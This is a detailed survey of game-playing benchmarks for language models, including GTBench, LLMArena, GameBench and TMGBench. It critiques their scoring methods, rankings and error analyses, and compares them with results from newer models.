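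A single game can change the models' ranking. Without Breakthrough, CodeLlama's average rises from -0.01 to 0.08 and Llama-3's drops from 0.04 to -0.01, which puts CodeLlama ahead. CodeLlama must have scored about -0.8 in Breakthrough, enough to outweigh its small advantage over Llama-3 in the other games.

The choice of opponent matters too. With the plain prompt, CodeLlama scored -0.01 against both GPT-3.5-turbo and the stronger GPT-4. Llama-2-70B lost by less to GPT-4 (-0.10) than to GPT-3.5-turbo (-0.20).

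Chain-of-thought prompting changed the stronger models' average scores against GPT-3.5-turbo only slightly. GPT-3.5-turbo went from 0.00 to 0.02, Llama-3 went from 0.04 to 0.07, and GPT-4 stayed at 0.13. CodeLlama fell from -0.01 to -0.09. Against GPT-4, Llama-2-70B fell from -0.10 to -0.23. When the opponent moved at random, only Mistral-7B improved substantially with chain-of-thought, and the more elaborate reasoning prompts made most models worse.

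Duan and colleagues conclude that strong models can use reasoning methods such as chain-of-thought, while weaker ones make additional mistakes as they reason. The weaker models' losses are large enough to take seriously, but the stronger models' gains are too small to separate from chance. The wording of the prompt also matters. Duan and colleagues tried five other chain-of-thought instructions with GPT-3.5-turbo, and all five did worse than the plain prompt.

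**Elo ratings.** In a separate comparison, six models received Elo ratings in five games.

| Model | Tic-Tac-Toe | Breakthrough | Blind auction | Kuhn poker | Liar's Dice | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1554 | 1667 | 1582 | 1480 | 1677 | 1592 |
| Llama-3-70B | 1372 | 1669 | 1524 | 1625 | 1695 | 1577 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 1580 | 1576 | 1514 | 1442 | 1459 | 1514 |
| CodeLlama-34B | 1590 | 1398 | 1533 | 1415 | 1374 | 1462 |
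| Llama-2-70B | 1479 | 1320 | 1484 | 1522 | 1485 | 1458 |
| Mistral-7B | 1440 | 1339 | 1362 | 1516 | 1310 | 1393 |

By Elo rating, Llama-3 leads in three games but comes last in Tic-Tac-Toe, where CodeLlama leads. CodeLlama comes last in Kuhn poker. GPT-4 has the best average although it leads only in the auction, and in Kuhn poker it ranks below Mistral-7B, a far smaller model. CodeLlama has a large lead over Llama-2-70B on NRA, but their average Elo ratings are almost equal, at 1462 and 1458. Duan and colleagues say they use Elo for zero-sum games, but their ratings include the blind auction, which is not zero-sum.

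### GPT-4's mistakes

Duan and colleagues went through 157 of GPT-4's turns by hand, all from matches with chain-of-thought against conventional programs. They sorted the mistakes into five types:

| Type of mistake | Share | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Factual error | 45.1% | The plan is reasonable, but the move does not carry it out |
| Endgame misdetection | 33.3% | The model misses an immediate win or loss |
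| Overconfidence | 15.7% | The model overlooks a risk |
| Misinterpretation | 9.8% | The model misreads the position |
| Calculation error | 9.8% | The arithmetic is wrong |

The shares add up to 114%, so some mistakes must have more than one label. Each share matches a whole number of cases out of 51 (23, 17, 8, 5 and 5), which suggests a sample of 51.

In one Tic-Tac-Toe match, the opponent had two marks in the middle column and the third square was free, but the model began setting up its own line instead of blocking. In a Connect-4 match, the model responded to an opponent's disc that it wrongly placed in the empty centre column, an error that is easy to make without a drawing of the board.

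In one Nim example, a model described the standard strategy correctly but misapplied it. The strategy is to write the pile sizes in binary and combine them digit by digit, putting a 1 wherever an odd number of piles has a 1. Until only piles of one match remain, a player wants to leave a result of zero. With piles of 3, 5 and 7 (011, 101 and 111), the result is 001, and removing one match from any pile brings it to zero. The model computed the result as 4, which it wrote in binary as 011. It then took four matches from the pile of 5, leaving 3, 1 and 7, a winning position for its opponent.

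Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, found a similar gap between plans and moves in poker. The small model Qwen2.5-3B correctly reasoned that it should fold a weak hand of a 3 and a 10, then raised. They used GPT-4.1-mini to score 20 samples of each model's reasoning from 0 to 2. Stronger models mostly acted on their own reasoning, and o4-mini scored 1.85 or higher for this consistency in both poker games. GPT-4.1-mini scored similarly for consistency but only about 1 for reasoning from game theory rather than rules of thumb. However, it was grading itself, and 20 samples per model is a small number.

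### A better yardstick for Kuhn poker

Tree search is a sensible opponent in board games because more simulations bring it closer to perfect play, but this does not hold when cards are hidden. Ponsen and colleagues ran tree search on Kuhn poker and found that it settled slightly off the known equilibrium and sometimes chose moves that are never better than the alternative. They judged that it would lose little to an equilibrium player, but that a well-prepared opponent could exploit it. GPT-4's win over tree search therefore does not show how close GPT-4 came to the best possible play.

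An equilibrium opponent for Kuhn poker would have been easy to build. In equilibrium, the second player always calls a bet with the King, never with the Jack, and one time in three with the Queen. After a pass, it always bets with the King and bluffs with the Jack one time in three. The first player has a range of equilibrium strategies, all of which lose an average of 1/18 of the ante per hand. The game therefore favours the second player, although GTBench's main table lists it as favouring the first. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that an algorithm called CFR+, which doesn't know the equilibrium in advance, came very close to one within 340 rounds of playing against itself.

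Replacing the opponent would not be enough, because GTBench's score counts hands won, not chips. Folding a weak hand saves chips, but GTBench counts it as a full loss. Consider a model that always bets, whatever its card, and moves first against a perfect equilibrium player. The six possible deals are equally likely:

- With the King, it wins both deals.
- With the Queen, it wins against the Jack, which folds, and loses to the King.
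- With the Jack, it loses to the King but wins two times out of three against the Queen, which usually folds.

In Kuhn poker, a player who always bets or calls wins 61% of deals on average when moving first against an equilibrium opponent. When it moves second, it wins between 56% and 61%, depending on which equilibrium strategy the opponent uses. Its normalized relative advantage (NRA) over both seats would be between 0.17 and 0.22, higher than GPT-4's average across the suite, yet it would lose about 0.11 of the ante per hand in chips. A positive score in GTBench's Kuhn poker can therefore come from reckless betting.

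Even a score in chips would miss some errors. A second player who never bluffs loses nothing extra against an equilibrium player, but an opponent who noticed could exploit this. A stricter measure is exploitability, the amount the best possible counter-strategy would win. Researchers could estimate it for a language model because each player in Kuhn poker faces only six situations. They would ask for a move in each one many times and work out the best reply to the resulting frequencies.

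### The same games in 2025 and 2026

Models improved at these games, but unevenly. In *TTT-Bench* (2025), OpenAI's o3-mini scored from 52% to 83% on questions about simple variants of Tic-Tac-Toe, while its published score on a set of high school mathematics problems was 97.3%.

*Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (Rada and Lisý, 2026) comes closest to rerunning GTBench. It builds on GTBench's design and tests newer models on three of its four deterministic games. As in GTBench, tree search had 1,000 simulations in Tic-Tac-Toe and Nim, but it had 5,000 in Connect-4. Models played 100 games each of Tic-Tac-Toe and Nim, and the three strongest also played 10 games of Connect-4. The results, converted to NRA, are as follows.

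| Model | Tic-Tac-Toe | Nim | Connect-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTBench's models (2024) | about -1 | about -1 | about -1 |
| GPT-5 mini | -0.07 | 0.36 | not tested |
| GPT-5.4 | -0.02 | 0.72 | -1 |
| GLM-5.2 | -0.02 | 0.88 | -1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.00 | 1.00 | -1 |

GTBench's claim that language models fail at deterministic games with complete information is out of date for Tic-Tac-Toe and Nim. The strongest models drew nearly every game of Tic-Tac-Toe, and a draw is the best possible result against perfect play.

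The Nim scores also undercut Duan and colleagues' explanation for the 2024 losses, that tree search with enough simulations plays almost perfectly. Nim with piles of 1, 3, 5 and 7 is a forced win for the second player, although GTBench's main table again lists the first player as having the advantage. If tree search played perfectly, it would have won at least the 50 games in which it moved second. Gemini 3.1 Pro won all 100, so tree search with 1,000 simulations plays Nim far from perfectly, and the 2024 models were losing to a beatable opponent.

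Some of the improvement could come from memorized strategies, which are widely available for both games. To test this, Rada and Lisý disguised the rules. In one version of Tic-Tac-Toe, players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. This is the same game, because the nine numbers fit into a 3-by-3 square in which every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15. Gemini 3.1 Pro played perfectly in every disguise, and GPT-5.4 chose a best move at least 97% of the time. The models often recognized the disguised game, so they may still have recalled its strategy, but they did not depend on the familiar wording.

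Connect-4 is the exception, as all three frontier models lost all ten games. They lost after an average of about ten moves of their own, whereas a perfectly played game lasts 41 moves in total. Their opponent had five times as many simulations as GTBench's, so the result is not a strict replication. Rada and Lisý also did not test the GPT-6 models. Still, the gap between Connect-4 and Nim makes sense, because Nim can be played perfectly with a short formula, while Connect-4 requires looking many moves ahead. Lanctot reports in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* that adding search significantly improves language models' play at Connect-4, chess and Hex.

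*The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) uses an exact Connect-4 solver that can grade individual moves, even when two moves lead to the same result. Future tests of the game could use such a solver instead of tree search.

GTBench's finding about reasoning prompts has held up less well. Newer models learn to reason at length during training, and more reasoning helps them. When Rada and Lisý raised the reasoning effort of GPT-5 mini from low to high, its share of best moves in Tic-Tac-Toe rose from 76% to 92%. GPT-5 nano's share rose from 73% to 88%, while its output grew from about 1,100 to 7,200 tokens per move, seven times GTBench's limit.

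The claim that models are competitive in games of chance holds for small games but less well for large ones. In Leduc Hold'em, a small poker game somewhat larger than Kuhn poker, Dai and colleagues had models play 100 games against a CFR+ program. GPT-4o and o4-mini each lost only 8 chips in total, which a player can lose in a single hand. In the much larger Limit Texas Hold'em, the two models lost 167 and 117 chips to a related program. In Shadarevian and colleagues' card games, 2026 models also broke even mostly in the smaller ones.

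Model rankings still change from game to game, and they can change even within a single game, depending on the measure. *Poker Arena* (2026) had seven frontier models play 50 tournaments of no-limit Texas Hold'em and scored them on nine measures, and four of the models led on at least one. Giving the models a memory that lasted between games helped GPT, hurt Kimi and made no difference to Claude.

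## LLMArena: seven games scored mainly by skill ratings

Language models in GTBench played mostly against conventional programs or one fixed model. LLMArena, which Chen and colleagues presented at the ACL language processing conference in August 2024, mostly has models play each other and ranks them with a rating system designed for video games.

LLMArena is easy to confuse with LMArena, a website once called Chatbot Arena and renamed Arena in January 2026. Its users see two anonymous models' answers side by side and vote for the better one. Arena (2026) counted more than 82 million votes by the end of June 2026. In LLMArena, the rules of each game, not votes, determine the score.

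### The seven games

| Game | What the players do | Abilities it is meant to test | Raw score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-Tac-Toe | Two models try to get three marks in a row | Strategic planning, spatial reasoning | TrueSkill rating |
| Connect-4 | Two models drop discs to line up four | Strategic planning, spatial reasoning | TrueSkill rating |
| Texas Hold'em | Two models with 100 chips each bet on hands made from two private and five shared cards | Numerical reasoning, opponent modelling, risk assessment | TrueSkill rating |
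| Bargaining | Two models have ten rounds to divide hats, balls and apples that each values differently | Numerical reasoning, communication, opponent modelling | TrueSkill rating |
| Undercover | The tested model, whose secret word differs from the others', hides among four GPT-3.5-Turbo players | Communication, opponent modelling, team collaboration | Share of games won |
| Sealed-bid auction | Two models each make one secret bid, and the higher bidder pays its bid | Numerical reasoning, opponent modelling | Average profit |
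| Hanabi | Two copies of one model see only each other's cards and give hints so that they can play cards in order | Team collaboration, strategic planning, numerical reasoning | Average points |

Opponent modelling means working out what another player holds or intends. MAgIC has a formula for each ability, but LLMArena only labels its games with the abilities. Chen and colleagues studied the abilities in separate experiments with seven of the models.

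Some of LLMArena's games only loosely match the abilities they are meant to test. Undercover is supposed to test team collaboration, but the tested model is the only undercover player and has no teammates. Hanabi is the only game that tests teamwork, and each model plays it with a copy of itself. In bargaining, both sides can gain from a deal, but the player whose share is worth more wins, so a model that accepts a good deal can still lose.

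LLMArena's software builds on PettingZoo, a library of multi-player games with a shared programming interface. *PettingZoo* (Terry, Black and colleagues, 2020) introduced the library for research on agents that learn by trial and error. The program gives one player an observation and any reward, takes that player's action, updates the game and moves on to the next player. When players must move simultaneously, as in the auction, the program can collect their actions one by one and hold them until the last is in. Terry and colleagues argue that this order matches how game code runs, and that interfaces in which everyone moves at once hide bugs. In a chasing game, for example, the targets could slip away after their pursuers had surrounded them but before the program checked for a capture.

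Anyone who writes a new game for the PettingZoo interface can add it to LLMArena. LLMArena prompts models to reason step by step in poker, the auction and Hanabi, but to give only their move in the two board games. The board-game prompts also include position hints, and most models made far more illegal moves without them.

### How TrueSkill works

Herbrich, Minka and Graepel, in *TrueSkill*, describe a rating system that Microsoft built to match players on its Xbox gaming service. Unlike Elo, TrueSkill keeps two numbers for each player, an estimate of skill (μ) and the uncertainty of that estimate (σ). Every player starts with a μ of 25 and a σ of 25/3, or about 8.33, so a new player's skill could plausibly be anywhere from about 8 to 42. (LLMArena's paper calls 8.33 a variance, but it is a standard deviation.)

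After a win, the two estimates change as follows:

winner's μ rises by (σ_W² / c) · v
loser's μ falls by (σ_L² / c) · v

Here c combines the uncertainty about both players' skills with the luck in a single game, and v measures how surprising the result was. According to Microsoft Research, v is close to zero when a clear favourite wins.

Lee's *TrueSkill* (2018), the documentation of a free Python version, gives an example in which two new players start at 25. The winner rises to 29.4, the loser drops to 20.6, and both uncertainties shrink to 7.2. PyPI's *A rating system for video games* shows that if a player rated 25 beats one rated 30, and both ratings are still as uncertain as a newcomer's, the winner gains 5.8 points instead of the 4.4 in the first example. By the same formula, the player rated 30 would have gained only about 3.2 points by winning.

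Ratings change much less as the system grows more certain of them. In an illustration by Chen and colleagues, Qwen-72B beats the higher-rated GPT-3.5-Turbo, but its rating rises only from 26.69 to 27.01, while GPT-3.5-Turbo's falls from 28.31 to 27.87. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rating changes more because it was less certain.

The ratings also predict results. The probability that player A beats player B is

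P = Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(2β² + σ_A² + σ_B²) )

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, and β, normally 25/6 or about 4.17, is the typical variation in a player's performance from game to game. Once both ratings are nearly certain, a lead of 4.17 points means a 76% chance of winning.

TrueSkill was designed to handle teams and games with more than two players, but LLMArena uses it only for four two-player games. Undercover, the only game with more players, is scored by plain win rate. The published ratings also omit their uncertainties, so readers can't tell which gaps between models are reliable.

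Chen and colleagues had each model play 100 games of Undercover and more than 50 of every other game, until the ratings settled. With 14 models, 50 games per model is about four per pair. The researchers ran all models at temperature 0, so a rematch at Tic-Tac-Toe or Connect-4 with the same model moving first will mostly repeat the earlier game, and extra matches add little information.

### One scale for seven games

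The paper's main table scales the scores in all seven games so that GPT-4 gets 100. Chen and colleagues don't state the rule, but the raw scores in their appendix are consistent with dividing each model's score by GPT-4's and multiplying by 100. In Tic-Tac-Toe, for example, GPT-3.5-Turbo has a rating of 24.03 and GPT-4 has 29.02, which gives GPT-3.5-Turbo a scaled score of 82.8.

| Model | Tic-Tac-Toe | Connect-4 | Hold'em | Bargaining | Undercover | Auction | Hanabi | Average |
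|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100.00 |
| Llama-2-70B | 82 | 96 | 98 | 89 | 85 | 94 | 80 | 89.27 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 83 | 96 | 81 | 99 | 93 | 84 | 84 | 88.64 |
| AgentLM-70B | 81 | 84 | 77 | 98 | 93 | 86 | 80 | 85.57 |
| Qwen-72B | 90 | 80 | 95 | 93 | 63 | 84 | 89 | 84.94 |
| Qwen-14B | 86 | 73 | 91 | 91 | 89 | 87 | 72 | 84.02 |
| SUS-Chat-34B | 80 | 96 | 84 | 75 | 89 | 66 | 86 | 82.34 |
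| Yi-34B | 78 | 95 | 86 | 74 | 96 | 89 | 34 | 79.03 |
| Vicuna-7B | 65 | 80 | 90 | 86 | 63 | 69 | 87 | 77.30 |
| DeepSeek-67B | 68 | 89 | 97 | 89 | 74 | 20 | 69 | 72.23 |
| AgentLM-7B | 68 | 90 | 85 | 84 | 67 | 0 | 98 | 70.32 |
| WizardLM-13B | 79 | 83 | 74 | 91 | 48 | 35 | 54 | 66.53 |
| AgentLM-13B | 79 | 89 | 87 | 95 | 63 | 30 | 22 | 66.48 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 81 | 73 | 96 | 93 | 74 | 15 | 0 | 61.64 |
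| *All 14 models* | 80 | 88 | 89 | 90 | 78 | 61 | 68 | 79.16 |
| *GPT-4's raw score* | 29.02 | 27.20 | 26.50 | 24.30 | 27 wins in 100 | 0.70 | 0.45 | |

GPT-4 leads in every game. Chen and colleagues put its average lead over the other models at 16.76 points, but their table gives 22.4. Llama-2-70B comes second, although it came last in both MAgIC and GTBench's comparison of average scores. Larger models do better overall. Models with around 70 billion parameters average about 83, the two with 34 billion about 81, and the smaller ones about 71.

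A score of 100 means only that a model matches GPT-4, which did not play all of these games well. In Undercover, GPT-4 won 27 of 100 games, whereas the undercover would survive 4/5 × 3/4 = 60% of the time if everyone voted at random and each of the two rounds eliminated one player.

The appendix also casts doubt on the paper's finding that Qwen-72B scored 25.93 points lower in Undercover than the much smaller Qwen-14B. The raw table lists 17 wins for both models. If that is correct, the two are tied.

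### What the average assumes

Dividing by GPT-4's score makes sense only if a score of zero means none of what is being measured. That is true of profits, points and wins, but TrueSkill ratings, like Elo ratings, start from an arbitrary value. If the ratings had started at 100 and the gaps between models had stayed the same, GPT-3.5-Turbo's normalized score in Tic-Tac-Toe would have been 95.2 instead of 82.8.

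A model that has not played any games can get a high normalized score. At the starting rating of 25, it would score 86 in Tic-Tac-Toe, 92 in Connect-4, 94 in Hold'em and 103 in bargaining. Its average of about 94 over the four rated games would put it second, behind GPT-4. In bargaining, all 14 models finished below their starting rating. This is possible because a loser's rating can drop by more than the winner's rises, but it is odd for every model to finish lower.

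Averaging also treats a point in one game as equal to a point in another. WizardLM-13B scored 74 in Hold'em, which by the TrueSkill formula means that GPT-4 should beat it about 88% of the time if the ratings are nearly certain. DeepSeek-67B also scored 74 in Undercover, but there the score means that it won 20 games out of 100 and GPT-4 won 27. Luck would produce a gap that large between equal players more than a quarter of the time.

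Games with a wide spread of scores affect the average most. Hold'em scores range from 74 to 100, while auction and Hanabi scores range from about 0 to 100. Without the auction and Hanabi, DeepSeek-7B rises from last place to ninth, GPT-3.5-Turbo moves just ahead of Llama-2-70B, and the gap between the group of largest models and the group of smallest models shrinks from 12 points to under 6.

### The auction and Hanabi

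Chen and colleagues conclude from the low averages in the auction and Hanabi that models find numerical reasoning, opponent modelling and teamwork especially hard. The averages alone can't support this, because scores in these two games can be near zero while the skill ratings stay close to 25. The paper's closer analysis of how the models played is better evidence.

For the auction, they compared bids with the Nash equilibrium, in which each of two bidders offers half of what the item is worth to it. Suppose the opponent's valuation is equally likely to be anything from 0 to M and the opponent bids half of it. A bid of b then wins with probability 2b/M, so a player who values the item at v has an expected profit of

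(v − b) · 2b / M

which is highest when b = v/2. Seven models played 100 auctions each against copies of themselves, and all but DeepSeek-7B tended to bid more than this. Their median bids were 52% above the equilibrium on average, or about 0.76 of the valuation. DeepSeek-67B bid away most of its profit to make sure it won.

The prompt may partly explain these bids. It describes winning the auction as the primary objective, and it refers to other bidders in the plural without giving their number or the range of valuations, both of which affect the equilibrium bid. With four bidders, the equilibrium bid would be 0.75 of the valuation, almost exactly what the models bid.

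A perfect game of Hanabi earns 10 points under the prompt's scoring rule, and GPT-4 averaged 0.45. Players spend tokens to give hints and regain tokens by discarding cards. The models gave many hints but seldom discarded, then played cards they knew too little about. The prompt is also inconsistent, since it first describes the game as ending after three mistakes and then gives the players a single life token. With scores this low, small differences can change the ranking. AgentLM-7B came second in Hanabi with 0.44 points, ahead of every 70-billion-parameter model, but last in the auction.

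### Connect-4 and the human players

To study planning, Chen and colleagues wrote a function that gives each Connect-4 position s a value:

V(s) = 10·(M₄ − O₄) + 5·(M₃ − O₃) + 2·(M₂ − O₂)

M₄, M₃ and M₂ are the numbers of lines of four, three and two consecutive discs the player has, and O₄, O₃ and O₂ are the same for the opponent. For instance, V is 4 for a player with two more pairs than its opponent and equal numbers of threes and fours. The reward for a move is the change in V.

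In random matches among seven models, the larger ones mostly earned positive average rewards and the smaller ones negative rewards. The scoring function measures good play only crudely because it ignores whether a player can still extend a line. Blocking an opponent's three-in-a-row earns nothing in itself, even when it prevents a loss, because the three discs stay on the board.

Human players also played five games of Connect-4 against each of the seven models and won all 35. Even GPT-4 sometimes overlooked a winning move. In one position, it had three discs in a diagonal and could have won in the fourth column, but it played in the first. When the opponent had the same threat, smaller models tended to drop a disc into the fourth column, which gave the opponent the support it needed to complete the diagonal. The models were weak at the game, but because they lost every time, the results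 can't be used to determine how weak they were or which came closest to winning.

### Clues, guesses and bets

In Undercover, an average of 95% of the models' clues accurately described their own secret words. Interpreting other players' clues was harder. GPT-3.5-Turbo guessed at least one other player's word in 86% of games and GPT-4 in 80%. But GPT-4 identified all the words in 20% of games, and no other model did so in more than 10%.

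GPT-4 was also the only model to work out that it was the undercover player. In one game, its word was "kangaroo" and the others' clues were about humps and deserts, so it concluded that it was the odd one out and voted for someone else. In a game where most players had the word "moon", AgentLM-7B mixed up who had given which clue and voted against a player who had correctly described a natural satellite. The real undercover player, whose word was "sun", had described it as big and hot.

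For poker, Chen and colleagues gave the models 100 fixed situations with two private and three shared cards, and estimated the chance of winning each by repeatedly dealing the remaining cards at random. Three models always chose to check or call, which means staying in without raising. Only GPT-4 ever bet all its chips, usually with a very strong hand, and only GPT-4 folded when its chance of winning fell below 40%. Chen and colleagues call the other models conservative and suggest that safety training made them wary of gambling. That could explain why they avoided large bets, but a cautious poker player would also fold weak hands.

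## New suites and new methods, each with its own games

MAgIC, GTBench and LLMArena share only a few games. Later suites added different ones, usually to cover something their papers say earlier suites lacked. Researchers who develop methods for improving a model's play also usually test those methods on scenarios of their own choosing.

### GameBench: nine games without strategy guides

For *GAMEBENCH*, Costarelli, Allen and colleagues (2024) looked for games that were unlikely to be well covered in models' training data, so they left out any with a published strategy guide or an online forum about improving at them. They name MAgIC, GTBench and LLMArena among the suites closest to theirs, and object that many of the games in those suites, such as Tic-Tac-Toe, poker and Connect-4, are common on the internet.

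The nine games they kept are *Air, Land, Sea*, *Arctic Scavengers*, *Are You the Traitor?*, *Codenames*, *Hive*, *Pit*, *Santorini*, *Two Rooms and a Boom* and *Sea Battle*. They include board games, card games and party games with hidden roles. Six involve abstract strategy, four involve talking to other players and four involve cooperation.

The filter reduces contamination but doesn't rule it out. When the researchers questioned GPT-4, its answers showed that its training data had covered the games and their rules, but they could not tell whether the data had also included strategy advice. They suggest, but did not run, an experiment that adds a strategy guide to the prompt for an obscure game and for a famous one. If the guide helps much more in the obscure game, the model probably had not seen such advice before.

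The players were a human, a program that moved at random, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, each with and without chain-of-thought prompting. GPT-4 also played with Reasoning via Planning (RAP), in which the model predicts how the game would continue after various moves and searches through those predictions.

Costarelli and colleagues rate the players with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that player i beats player j is

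P = e^(βᵢ) / (e^(βᵢ) + e^(βⱼ))

where β is a player's rating. This is the Elo curve on a different scale, and a gap of 1 corresponds to about 174 Elo points, or a 73% chance of winning. Unlike Elo, the Bradley–Terry model fits all the matches at once and assumes that skill stays fixed, which suits a language model that doesn't learn between games. The overall rating gives each game equal weight.

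| Player | Overall rating | Average score per match (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 1.76 | 0.85 |
| GPT-4 with chain-of-thought | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| GPT-3.5 with chain-of-thought | 0.06 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4 with RAP | -0.10 | 0.62 |
| GPT-3.5 | -0.48 | 0.48 |
| Random moves | -0.50 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4 | -0.89 | 0.31 |

By these ratings, the human would beat the best model about 83% of the time, and plain GPT-4 would beat a random player only about 40% of the time. Costarelli and colleagues blame GPT-4's result mostly on *Sea Battle*, where they say it lost every match, but their tables give it an average score of 0.20 in that game and 0.00 in *Air, Land, Sea*. GPT-4 also has a lower rating than the random player in seven of the nine games.

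The human result is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the human player was one of the benchmark's creators, who played few matches and skipped the two hidden-role games. The ratings table still includes a human rating for both of those games.

Costarelli and colleagues tentatively conclude that OpenAI's newer model was no better at strategic reasoning on its own but gained more from prompting methods. Two models and a small, uneven set of matches can't support such a general claim. The comparison with humans is also out of date because it uses models from 2023.

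### TMGBench: every type of two-by-two game

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2024) argue that studies reuse a few famous games, that models have probably seen those games in training, and that the games are becoming too easy. To address the first problem, *TMGBench* covers all 144 types of two-player game in which each player has two actions.

The number 144 comes from counting orders of preference. A 2×2 game has four outcomes, and if neither player is indifferent between any two of them, each player can rank them in 24 ways. That gives 24 × 24 = 576 combinations. Swapping the names of Row's two actions, or of Column's, doesn't change the game, so each game appears four times in that count. This leaves 576 / 4 = 144 distinct games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma.

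Models read the payoffs of these games and list every Nash equilibrium, without playing. The published percentages imply that 108 types have one equilibrium, 18 have two and 18 have none. The answer key counts only equilibria in which each player always takes the same action. The 18 types whose correct answer is "none" still have an equilibrium in which the players choose at random with specific probabilities.

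The strictest of the three scores is the perfect accuracy rate, the share of answers that match the key exactly. The inconsistency degree measures how far a model's answers are from the key over repeated tests, so it gives credit for partly correct answers. The bias degree compares a model's answers to each game with its answers to the mirror-image game, in which the two players swap places. A model that reasons consistently should give mirrored answers.

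These are the perfect accuracy rates on the plain numerical games, in percent.

| Model | Immediate answer | Chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 99.1 | 98.8 |
| DeepSeek's reasoning model | 98.8 | 97.7 |
| o3-mini | 93.4 | 93.2 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 20.8 | 86.1 |
| GPT-4o | 52.1 | 80.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 59.4 | 79.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 74.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 13.0 | 54.3 |
| Qwen2-72B | 43.1 | 46.2 |
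| Claude 3 Haiku | 24.3 | 40.3 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 30.2 | 34.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.8 | 22.6 |

By 2025, models trained to reason at length had nearly solved this part of the benchmark. Telling them to think step by step made no difference, though it made a very large difference for some other models.

Games with one equilibrium are the easiest, because at least one player has an action that is better whatever the other does, and the other player only has to respond to it. Wang, Feng and colleagues therefore tried a prompt that tells the model to reason from the other player's point of view. The table shows the perfect accuracy rate with ordinary chain-of-thought and then with this prompt.

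| Model | No equilibrium | One equilibrium | Two equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35 → 43 | 92 → 95 | 54 → 50 |
| GPT-4o mini | 25 → 25 | 72 → 100 | 71 → 47 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86 → 68 | 89 → 92 | 18 → 47 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 8 → 3 | 66 → 50 | 25 → 69 |

Every model improved on at least one kind of game and got worse on another. On GPT-4o mini, the prompt would have looked very effective if it had been tested only on the Prisoner's Dilemma and similar games.

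To deal with memorized scenarios, Wang, Feng and colleagues had GPT-4o write five stories for each type of game, which people then checked. In the stories, the players are people, companies, countries or the like, and the payoffs are events that matter to them. The underlying game stays the same, but o3-mini, GPT-4o and Gemma all did worse on the stories. On games without an equilibrium, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 86% to less than a quarter of that.

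Finally, the benchmark combines story games into larger tasks. A model gets three, five or ten games, either one after another or all at once, and passes only if every answer is right. In a nested task, a choice in one game limits the options in a more important one, so the model has to accept a worse result at first to get the best result later. Of the four models tested this way, GPT-4o did far worse than the others on long series of games, and even the best model, o3-mini, sometimes failed.

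Accuracy fell as the number of games grew, partly because each added game is another chance to make a mistake. A model that solves each game 93% of the time will get ten in a row right only about half the time (0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.48), even if combining the games adds no difficulty. With only 20 runs per setting, the experiment can't provide much evidence about whether combining them makes them harder.

### Five more suites

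**clembench** is a suite of dialogue games that Schlangen, Hakimov and colleagues have run since 2023 and describe in *A Third Paradigm for LLM Evaluation* (2025). In its version of Taboo, one player describes a word without using certain related words, and the other tries to guess it. The same model usually plays both parts. A program called the Game Master passes messages between the players and enforces the rules.

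The text version has 14 games with 817 fixed instances, and the software combines the results into a score from 0 to 100, called the clemscore. On four of the games, human players averaged 86.9 for quality of play, and the best model on the leaderboard, o3-mini, averaged 82.2.

Schlangen and colleagues write that researchers built many earlier frameworks for a single round of testing, with little thought to whether others could reuse the code. Their software lets users add a simple game in two or three hours. This helps anyone with a specific question, but it also makes it easier for everyone to have their own games, and scores are comparable only between models that played the same version of the suite.

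*LLMsPark* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tests 15 models on the Prisoner's Dilemma, a Trust Game, Nim, the Dictator Game and Who Is Spy (also called Undercover). The paper cites a lack of tests of social strategy and calls its suite the first to evaluate language models as agents in game-theoretic settings. MAgIC, GTBench, LLMArena and GameBench were already out when it appeared in November 2025, but none of them is in its reference list. The models it tests date from about 2023.

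LLMsPark mainly uses Elo ratings that start at 1000. GPT-4 has the highest rating in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma (1286) and the repeated Trust Game (1248), but its rating in the single-round Trust Game is only 872. In the Dictator Game, one player divides some resources and the other must accept the split, so players need no strategic reasoning and the Elo rating rewards selfishness.

The ratings for Nim and the repeated Trust Game are also suspiciously alike. For 13 of the 14 models they differ by less than nine points, although one match between equally rated players moves each rating by 16. Two unrelated games are unlikely to produce ratings this close, so one of the columns may be a mistake.

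**WGSR-Bench.** In *WGSR-Bench*, Yin, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue that the games in suites such as GTBench and MAgIC are too simple, while tests in complex games such as StarCraft measure little more than who won. They drew 1,208 questions from replays on a Chinese wargaming platform. The questions separately test how well a model reads the situation, understands its opponent and chooses a plan.

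Most of the benchmark therefore consists of questions about games, scored by the percentage answered correctly. Human volunteers scored 79.9 on reading the situation, while the best model, Doubao-v1, scored 58.2. People with only basic knowledge of game theory scored 77.9 on understanding the opponent, while the best model, DeepSeek R1, scored 49.1.

*LUDOBENCH* (Jain and Kumar, 2026) tests models on Ludo, in which players roll dice and race four pieces each around a board. Jain and Kumar found no earlier benchmark for the game, and they criticize GameBench for combining its results without breaking them down by type of situation. Their suite has 480 board positions in 12 categories, and the model chooses which piece to move in each position. One category repeats the same positions with a story in which an opponent has wronged the player, and the story sometimes changed the models' moves.

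The main score is how often a model makes the same choice as a search program that looks two moves ahead. All six models did so between 40% and 46% of the time. These rates are hard to interpret because a player has at most four pieces to choose from, so even random choices would often match. The search program is also a modest standard, as it won only 59% of its games against a simple rule-based player. The models were mostly small or old for 2026, including Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma-3-12B.

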